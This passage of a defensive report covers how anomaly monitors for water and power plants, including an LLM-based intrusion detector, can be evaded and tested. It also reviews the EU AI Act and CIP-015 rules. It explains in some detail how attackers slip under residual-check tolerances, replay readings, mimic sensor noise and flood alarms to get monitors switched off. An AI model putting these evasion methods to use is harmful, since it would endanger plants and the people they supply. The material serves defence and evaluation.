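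Randomized smoothing has only recently been applied to infrastructure data. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared its guarantees with results from attacks transferred from a surrogate model. Measured robustness was higher than the guaranteed accuracy in every case, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because measured robustness counts only samples that the monitor classified correctly before the attack. The attacks also weren't designed for the smoothed model, so the test checks the calculations but gives little idea of what an adaptive attacker could do beyond the certified radius. Within that radius, the guarantee covers adaptive attackers too.

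*Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) combines smoothing with an ensemble, and notes that earlier work hadn't thoroughly tested smoothing on different kinds of time-series classifier. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) certifies anomaly detectors using dynamic time warping, a distance measure that allows for stretching and compression in time. This measure is better suited to delayed readings, which can be far from the originals by the usual measure even though the pattern is the same.

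Formal verification gives a similar guarantee without random noise, by proving mathematically that the model classifies every input in a given range the same way. NIST notes that these methods need a lot of computing power, don't scale well to large neural networks and support only some of the operations those networks use.

One compromised sensor can report a value far outside any radius that smoothing is likely to certify, so certification is more useful against attacks that shift every signal slightly, such as Ghosh and colleagues' 1% shift.

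### Authenticated telemetry

A utility can also make false readings harder to deliver by authenticating its telemetry. The sending device calculates a short code from the reading, a counter and a secret key, and attaches the code to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. Someone on the network who changes 790 mm to 500 mm can't produce a matching code without the key. The counter lets the receiver reject old messages that an attacker has recorded and resent, because their counter values have already been used.

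Cryptographically authenticating messages between the controllers and the SCADA system would stop an attacker positioned between them from sending each a different value, which is how most of the successful concealment on water data worked. It shouldn't add many false alarms, since the genuine messages it rejected would mainly be damaged or badly delayed. However, Ghaeini, Tippenhauer and Zhou (2019) point out in *Zero Residual Attacks on Industrial Control Systems and Stateful Countermeasures* that existing systems often can't run modern cryptography because of compatibility and performance problems.

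The protection depends on the key and the device that holds it. A compromised controller will attach a valid code to a false reading, and at Natanz the false values originated inside the controllers. If the controller adds the code, readings are also unprotected on the cable from the sensor to the controller.

### A second sensor on a separate path

Suppose a tank overflows at 1,000 mm. Its main level sensor reports over the plant network, and a second sensor of a different type has its own cable to a separate recorder. Their readings normally differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 mm, and the recorder raises an alarm if they differ by more than 20 mm. An attacker holds the network reading at 700 mm while the inlet is open and the level rises by 10 mm a minute.

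| Minute | True level | Network sensor | Separate sensor | Difference | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 mm | 700 mm | 703 mm | 3 mm | No |
| 1 | 710 mm | 700 mm | 708 mm | 8 mm | No |
| 2 | 720 mm | 700 mm | 722 mm | 22 mm | Yes |
| 3 | 730 mm | 700 mm | 729 mm | 29 mm | Yes |

The alarm sounds after two minutes, 28 minutes before the tank overflows. An adaptive attacker who knows about the second sensor could keep the false reading just inside the limit, but the reading would then never be wrong by much more than 20 mm. Knowing more about the monitor would not let the attacker increase this error, because the comparison uses no learned model that could be evaded.

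If the sensors' errors are normally distributed and the recorder compares them once a minute, a limit of 20 mm produces about one false alarm every 11 days. A limit of 15 mm would produce nearly four a day. When the two sensors disagree, operators need a third source to tell which one is wrong. In this case, the open inlet supports the separate sensor's reading.

The arrangement works only if the attacker cannot reach the second sensor, its cable or the recorder. It also fails if somebody later connects the recorder to the plant network for convenience, or if both sensors have the same remotely adjustable settings. A second sensor costs money to install and maintain, so a utility might reserve it for the few measurements where a false reading could do the most harm.

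### Checks against physical laws

A physical check can act as another sensor. For a tank with cross-section $A$, inflow $Q^{\text{in}}$ and outflow $Q^{\text{out}}$, the level $h$ should follow

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{Q^{\text{in}}_k - Q^{\text{out}}_k}{A}\,\Delta t,$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between readings. The gap between the predicted and reported levels is the residual, $r_k$. Because meters are never perfect, a common check ignores the first part of each gap, $\alpha$, and adds up the rest:

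$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + |r_k| - \alpha).$$

The check raises an alarm when $S_k$ passes a limit. Ghaeini and colleagues showed how an attacker who knows the check can exploit the tolerance $\alpha$. If every gap stays at or below $\alpha$, $S_k$ stays at zero, whatever the alarm limit is. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 mm and the check runs once a minute. A reported level that falls behind the true one by 0.5 mm a minute will be 300 mm too low after ten hours. The researchers used this kind of attack on SWaT to try to make a tank overflow. The attacker had to predict both the tank's true behaviour and the check's estimate, and sensor noise made the estimate harder to predict.

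One countermeasure calculates totals over the previous two minutes, including prediction errors, changes in the reported level and past commands to the pumps and valves. A classifier then decides whether they look like an attack. The best of nine classifiers, a random forest, had a recall of 99.6% and a false positive rate of 0.04%. If it made a decision every second, that rate would still mean about 35 false alarms a day. A support vector machine given the same information had a recall of only 15%.

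When the team simulated extra noise, the random forest's recall fell to between 95.5% and 99.2%, based on the paper's false negative rates. The paper reports a sensitivity above 99% throughout, but in the noise tests that figure matches the share of normal samples the model classified as normal.

These are good results, but the test was narrow. The random forest learned from labelled examples of the same attack it was tested on, and the random split could put neighbouring readings in both the training and test sets. Nobody tested the defence against an attacker who knew about the two-minute totals. Detecting slow drifts would probably require totals over longer periods. In the example above, a water balance over the full ten hours would be out by 300 mm, and a flow meter error equivalent to 0.2 mm a minute would explain only 120 mm of the discrepancy.

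A water balance check depends on untampered flow readings, so an attacker who controls the level sensor and both flow meters can evade it by making their readings agree. Ghaeini and colleagues also assume that nobody has broken into the monitoring system.

### Noise fingerprints

Every sensor's noise has its own typical size and pattern. A detector can learn this fingerprint from the residuals and raise an alarm when it changes. If an attacker replaces a level sensor's readings with calculated values, those values may be too smooth or have the wrong kind of noise. The test for missing noise in power-grid data works on the same principle.

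Ghaeini and colleagues anticipated this defence by making their attack copy the sensor's real noise at 70% of its usual size. The copied noise had the right shape, but a detector that also measured its size might have caught the attack. An estimate of the noise level from 100 independent readings is typically off by about 7%, so a 30% drop would stand out. An attacker who knew this could copy the noise at full size.

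A sensor's noise fingerprint can't expose an attacker who adds a constant to genuine readings or replays the same sensor's old ones, because those readings still contain the sensor's real noise. Temperature, maintenance and age can change that noise, so engineers would have to relearn the fingerprint from time to time or accept more false alarms. Relearning gives an attacker a chance to poison the fingerprint.

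### Physical watermarking

A steady plant is an easy target for replay attacks because yesterday's readings look like today's. Physical watermarking makes the readings differ by having the controller add a small, secret random signal to its commands. Live readings should show the effect of the current signal, whereas replayed readings contain the effect of an old one or none.

Suppose a controller raises or lowers a pump's speed very slightly each minute, at random. Write $w_k = +1$ for a change that should raise the level and $w_k = -1$ for one that should lower it. The effect is $g$ millimetres, and noise with a standard deviation of $s$ obscures it. Over $N$ minutes, the detector calculates

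$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k\,r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the part of each level change that the ordinary commands don't explain. For live readings, $C$ should be close to $g$. For a replay it should be close to zero. In either case its random error is about $s/\sqrt{N}$.

If $g$ is 0.2 mm and $s$ is 1 mm, the two averages are four standard errors apart after 400 minutes. If the detector raised an alarm when $C$ fell below 0.1 mm, it would miss about 2.3% of replays and raise a false alarm in about 2.3% of tests, or roughly once every 12 days. Nearly seven hours may be too long to wait for a result. Doubling the watermark's effect would cut the wait to 100 minutes, but it would disturb the process more and wear the pump faster. A pump that can only be on or off can't carry this kind of signal, although the controller could vary when the pump switches.

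This defence depends on the controller and on keeping the random signal secret. An adaptive attacker who can see the live commands and predict how the tank will respond could add the expected effect to the replayed readings. Watermarking also doesn't detect an attacker who shifts live readings by a constant amount, because the shifted readings still show the watermark's effect. It complements the second level sensor, which would expose a large enough shift.

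### Watching traffic and process data together

Traffic monitors and process monitors catch different attacks, so a utility that runs both is more likely to notice an intruder. In Ghaeini and colleagues' system, for example, small computers recorded messages between the sensors and the controllers, and a central server recorded traffic at the SCADA level. Comparing the two records would reveal an attacker who changes readings between those two points.

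Adding a second monitor can help less than it appears to. If a traffic monitor misses 40% of attacks and a process monitor misses 30%, the two together miss 12% only if their failures are independent. An adaptive attacker will look for attacks that both miss, and in the worst case the pair misses 30%, the same as the process monitor alone. Operators also receive false alarms from both monitors, so each monitor would need a stricter alarm threshold to keep the total number of false alarms the same.

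Joint monitoring depends on the recording devices and their connection to the server. The two kinds of data also shouldn't pass through the same gateway.

### Limits on access to the monitor

Attacks that work by trial and error need feedback. A utility can reduce that feedback by showing alarms only to the staff who need them, keeping numerical scores off shared screens and logs, and limiting how many inputs anyone can submit. It can also investigate long series of nearly identical inputs. Hiding the scores but not the alarms only slows an attacker down, because some methods just need to know whether the model raised an alarm.

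These limits don't add false alarms, but they work only while the attacker has no copy of the model and no good surrogate. They don't stop replay, flat lines or delayed messages, which need no feedback. Operators' screens must also show the alarms, so an insider in the control room will still see them.

### Shutdowns and manual operation

Since no detector catches everything, a plant also needs ways to limit the damage from an undetected attack. In the tank example, a float switch at 950 mm could close the inlet without using the network or any software. If the valve takes two minutes to close, the level would stop at about 970 mm, below the rim.

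Suppose the monitor misses 10% of attempts to overflow the tank and the float switch fails 1% of the time. If the two share no parts, the chance that an attempt succeeds is

$$0.10 \times 0.01 = 0.1\%.$$

If the attacker learns to evade the monitor every time, the chance rises to only 1%, because fooling the monitor does not affect the switch. The calculation no longer holds if the safety device relies on the same data as the monitor. Stuxnet's replay worked at Natanz because the pressure protection had no separate source of data. A safety system therefore needs its own sensors and controller, and staff should be able to change its settings only on site.

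An attacker may also want a shutdown. Stopping a pump protects the tank but may leave a town short of water, and a grid operator can't just switch off the grid. If alarm flooding can trigger an automatic shutdown, the attacker doesn't need to damage anything. Engineers could let the simple, independent devices act automatically and have a person confirm the learned monitor's alarms before anything stops. Fixed limits also miss harm that builds up while readings stay in the normal range, such as slow wear on a machine.

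Manual operation covers some of these gaps. Flatscher and colleagues cite a US water treatment plant where an intruder reportedly tried to raise the sodium hydroxide to a dangerous level before an operator noticed and stopped it. A former city manager later said it was an employee's mistake, not an intrusion, but the operator's check worked either way. To run a plant by hand, staff need gauges they can read on the equipment, valves they can turn without the control system, and enough people who have practised doing it. If every screen in the control room shows the tank at 700 mm, they may have no reason to go and look unless they already take regular readings at the tank.

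## How should a monitor be tested, and what do the rules require?

A robustness test should measure how often a specified attacker can get past the monitor within the limits of a real plant, and how many false alarms the monitor raises at the same threshold. Much published research leaves out at least one of these, and the rules don't require a test that includes them all. From December 2027, EU law will require makers of some monitors to address evasion. The US grid standard on network monitoring requires operators to look for anomalies but not to test whether an attacker could hide them.

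### Describing the attacker

Testers should write down the attacker's goal, access and knowledge before they start, because a success rate is hard to interpret without them. For a water tank, the attacker might want to hide an overflow and might be able to change the level and outflow readings between one controller and the SCADA system. The attacker might also have a month of recordings, but be unable to see the monitor's alarms and have to choose each false value before the next reading arrives. Another engineer can then repeat the test, or object that a real intruder could also reach the inflow meter.

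The benchmark by Ghosh and colleagues has a fairly complete description of this kind. It requires false readings to stay within each sensor's range, fit the other signals and be consistent across overlapping time windows. They criticise earlier studies for assuming that the attacker knows how the monitor prepares its data, and for documenting that preparation so poorly that the results are hard to reproduce. But their own attacker can query the detector, so a utility should test its monitor against attackers with and without that feedback.

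The physical limits on the simulated attacker need similar care, because setting them too tightly makes the monitor look safer than it is. If a plant's engineers tolerate a 2% mismatch between two flow meters, the test should allow the attacker the full 2%.

It makes sense to begin testing with flat lines, replay and delayed messages, which have defeated several published detectors. A monitor that fails these doesn't need a more elaborate test yet. If it passes, testers can move on to surrogate and white-box attacks, and then to an adaptive attacker. The people playing that attacker need full details of the defence and enough time to design attacks that evade it.

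Their failure would still be weak evidence if they searched badly. A few checks can reveal a bad search:

- An attacker who can change every reading by any amount should nearly always succeed at concealment, since they can simply send normal data.
- Allowing larger changes should never reduce the best success rate.
- A white-box attack should do at least as well as one built on a surrogate.

Pozdnyakov and colleagues' fault-diagnosis results fail the last check. At the larger shifts, their surrogate attack did more damage than their white-box attack, so the white-box figures can't be the worst case.

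The number of attacks also limits what a test can establish. If a monitor detects all $N$ attacks in a test, the highest miss rate that is still consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}.$$

The formula gives about 8% for the 36 attacks in SWaT. It assumes that the attacks are independent and typical of what the plant will face, which is optimistic for attacks that one team staged in four days.

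### How a monitor that flags everything can win

Robustness tests often contain far more attack data than a working plant would produce, because testers are mainly interested in altered attacks. Suppose a test has 900 altered attack samples and 100 normal ones. Monitor A raises an alarm at every sample, while Monitor B catches most attacks and rarely raises a false alarm.

| | Attack samples flagged | Normal samples flagged | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
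|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 90.0% | 100% | 0.95 | 100% |
| Monitor B | 800 of 900 | 2 of 100 | 89.8% | 89% | 0.94 | 2% |

Monitor A scores higher than Monitor B on accuracy, recall and F1, although its alarms carry no information. Only the false positive rate reveals this problem. On a normal day with one decision a minute, A would raise 1,440 false alarms and B about 29. If attacks took up 1% of the time, A's accuracy would fall to 1% and B's would rise to about 98%.

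*SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 609 papers published by 2021 that proposed industrial intrusion detectors. At least a fifth of the papers that reported recall gave no figure that reflects false alarms, so a detector like A would have looked perfect in them. Of the 354 papers that used at least one of accuracy, precision, recall and F1, only 82 gave all four. Another 157 papers gave no quantitative measure of detection.

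The simplest remedy is to publish four counts: attack samples flagged and missed, and normal samples flagged and passed. Readers can calculate all the usual measures from these counts, but they can't recover the counts from an F1 score alone. Lamberts and colleagues found the counts in only 59 papers. Robustness test results should include the counts from before and after the attack, with the threshold unchanged.

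### Scoring whole attacks

Counting samples gives long attacks more weight than short ones. Suppose a test contains one attack of 500 minutes and four of 25 minutes. A monitor that flags every minute of the long attack and misses the others has a recall of 83%, but it has detected one attack in five. A monitor that flags five minutes of each attack has a recall of 4%, but it would have alerted operators to all five.

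Counting attacks has its own weakness, because a long attack can coincide with a false alarm. If a monitor has a false positive rate $F$ and its false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one during $n$ decisions is

$$1-(1-F)^n.$$

With $F$ at 1%, a monitor that raised alarms at random would still detect the 500-minute attack 99% of the time and each 25-minute attack 22% of the time. Testers can correct for this by checking how often the monitor raises an alarm in normal stretches of the same length. They should also count a detection only if it leaves time to act. If a tank will overflow in 30 minutes and staff need ten minutes to close the inlet by hand, an alarm after 25 minutes is too late.

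Lamberts and colleagues found that measures based on individual samples made up 89.8% of the measures researchers used, although their flaws on time series had been known since 2014. Detection delay appeared in 48 papers, and newer time-aware measures appeared in 16. The newer measures also have problems, so a utility may find a list of attacks, with the detection delay for each, more useful than another combined score.

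The labels can distort either kind of count. In SWaT, an attack's effects may appear only after some time and continue after the attack stops. In one of the SWaT trials described earlier, the attack falsified a tank level for twelve minutes, and the plant then took nearly two hours to settle. Alarms during the recovery would correctly indicate that something was wrong, but if the labels marked only the twelve minutes as an attack, nearly all of those alarms would count as false. Testers can score recovery periods separately instead of labeling them normal.

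### What the public datasets leave untested

The papers in the review used 1.3 datasets on average, and 509 of the 609 used just one. Only a third used any public dataset, though the share was rising. Two datasets, SWaT and a recording of traffic from a miniature gas pipeline, appeared in 20.4% of the papers. Researchers who used several datasets mostly took them from the same laboratory, so a good result on two of them is weaker support than a good result on two datasets from different laboratories.

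The two favourite datasets also have opposite gaps. SWaT's attacks were never repeated, so a test can't show whether a monitor catches a given attack reliably or caught it once by chance. The gas pipeline recording repeats its 35 attacks, sometimes with slight variations, but has no separate stretch of normal data for training an anomaly detector. In one study that Lamberts and colleagues examined, the researchers shuffled all the recording's messages before dividing them into training and test sets, so their classifiers had probably seen examples of every attack before the test. To measure how a monitor handles new attacks, testers need to keep every example of some attacks out of the training data.

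The review stops at 2021, but in a 2026 study Kampourakis and colleagues raise a related objection to how the datasets label attacks, which is that a single "attack" label covers events that need different responses. A sudden spike from a slammed valve may call for an immediate shutdown, while a slow sensor drift may call for recalibration over several hours. They divided recordings into stretches of 60 samples and used simple formulas to label each attack stretch by its most prominent behaviour, such as drift or repetition. The drop in a classifier's score on SWaT, mentioned earlier, was the largest of three. The score fell from 85% to 43% on WADI and from 77% to 58% on HAI, another public dataset of process data.

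Kampourakis and colleagues caution that the drops don't prove the original scores hid missed attacks, since naming a behaviour is harder than spotting an attack. Their labels are also approximate. Two of the researchers inspected 60 stretches by eye and almost always agreed with the labels, but they had designed the formulas that produced them.

They also measured the largest jump between consecutive readings in each stretch, in standard deviations, which may matter more for evasion. On SWaT, the median jump was 0.216 in normal operation and only 0.032 during attacks, so the typical attack stretch was unusually still. A detector could score well on SWaT partly by learning to recognise stillness, and an attacker who kept the readings moving naturally might then escape it. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, but reporting recall separately for frozen, drifting and jumping signals would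 show whether a detector has this weakness.

### Keeping tests away from the live plant

Evasion tests belong on an offline copy of the monitor, a simulator or a testbed. In a working plant, a false reading could mislead an operator who doesn't know about the test, or cause a controller to open a valve.

In their joint guidance of December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to start testing on equipment built for the purpose, where simple set-ups make tests quick to repeat. Operators can then move to more realistic systems outside production, including ones with real hardware in the loop, and go into production only after enough testing elsewhere. For an evasion test, that could mean first altering recorded readings, then using a simulator that reacts to the false readings, and then using a testbed with real controllers. On the live plant, the utility can run the monitor silently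 on true readings to measure its false alarms.

The offline copy also needs protection because it combines the model with months of plant data, which an attacker would want for a white-box attack. The guidance warns against exposing production data in test environments and notes that attackers could use centralised operating data to plan more targeted physical damage.

### What the December 2025 guidance advises

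Agencies from seven countries wrote the guidance, which is voluntary and covers machine learning in industrial systems generally. It lists manipulation of AI data, models and software as a risk that could produce wrong outputs or bypass safety measures. It recommends that operators include adversarial inputs and poisoning when they work out how someone might attack their systems, and that they run regular red-team exercises. It sets no pass mark and doesn't describe an evasion test in any detail.

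CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging the inputs and outputs of AI components, keeping people involved in important decisions, and comparing the expected number of false positives with how often real events occur. They want staff to be able to check an AI system's output with other sensors or their own senses. They also prefer designs that send data out of the plant network without giving the AI system a permanent way back in. This limits the damage if someone takes over the monitor, but it doesn't stop false readings from reaching it.

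The agencies' advice on fallback is harder to apply to evasion. They recommend setting thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI systems, for example when the AI system's performance drops too low. If an attacker successfully hides an attack from the monitor, staff see no drop because they don't know about the missed alarms. An attacker might also trigger many false alarms, causing a visible drop, to get the monitor switched off. A utility could instead base fallback on an independent sign of trouble, such as two level sensors that disagree, and keep the learned monitor running while staff investigate.

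### When does the EU AI Act apply?

The AI Act is binding law, but its security requirements cover only "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their outputs or performance. Providers must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks, which explicitly include model evasion and data poisoning. The duty falls mainly on the company that supplies the system, though a utility that builds a monitor for its own use can count as the provider. Article 15 also requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it, but it doesn't set a maximum success rate for evasion attacks.

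A monitor at a water, gas, heating or electricity supplier can be high-risk if it is a safety component. The Act's original recitals give water pressure monitoring systems as an example and say that components meant solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. So a model that watches tank levels to prevent an overflow is likely to be covered, but a network traffic monitor sold only to find intruders probably isn't.

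The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition. A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. It's not entirely clear whether the definition covers a monitor that looks for both intrusions and dangerous process states. Its purpose isn't solely cybersecurity, so a cautious provider would treat it as covered. Even the exclusion for pure cybersecurity tools is less secure than an explicit exemption would be, because it appears in a recital, and recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles.

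The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to safety components in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A supplier that sells the first unit of a monitor in November 2027 can therefore keep selling identical units under the exemption. Even exempt systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities, which could affect publicly run water services.

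Products covered by the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they meet certain conditions in that law.

Providers still lack detailed instructions for showing compliance. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Until a cybersecurity standard appears, a provider must decide for itself what counts as an adequate evasion test, and a utility buying a monitor would benefit from writing its own test into the contract.

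### What CIP-015 asks of grid operators

In June 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved CIP-015-1, a binding standard for the US high-voltage grid. It applies to the control systems with the greatest potential impact on the grid, and to medium-impact systems with outside network connections. Operators must collect data on traffic inside their protected networks, detect anomalous activity and evaluate it to decide what to do. As approved, the standard gives control centres until 2028 to comply and other sites until 2030.

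Operators can choose their own detection method, so they don't have to use machine learning or test a learned monitor against evasion. An operator could meet the standard with a monitor that misses an attack whenever the attacker delays a few messages. The standard also concerns network activity, so it doesn't require operators to check whether a voltage reading in a well-formed message is true.

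The standard requires operators to protect the monitoring data they collect from unauthorised changes or deletion, which makes it harder for an intruder to alter past records. But operators have to retain only the data linked to activity they judged anomalous, and only until they have dealt with it. If an attacker conceals the activity, nobody judges it anomalous, and the operator may delete the data an investigator would need. Keeping a sample of ordinary traffic for several months would go beyond the standard, but it would give investigators something to examine if damage came to light later.
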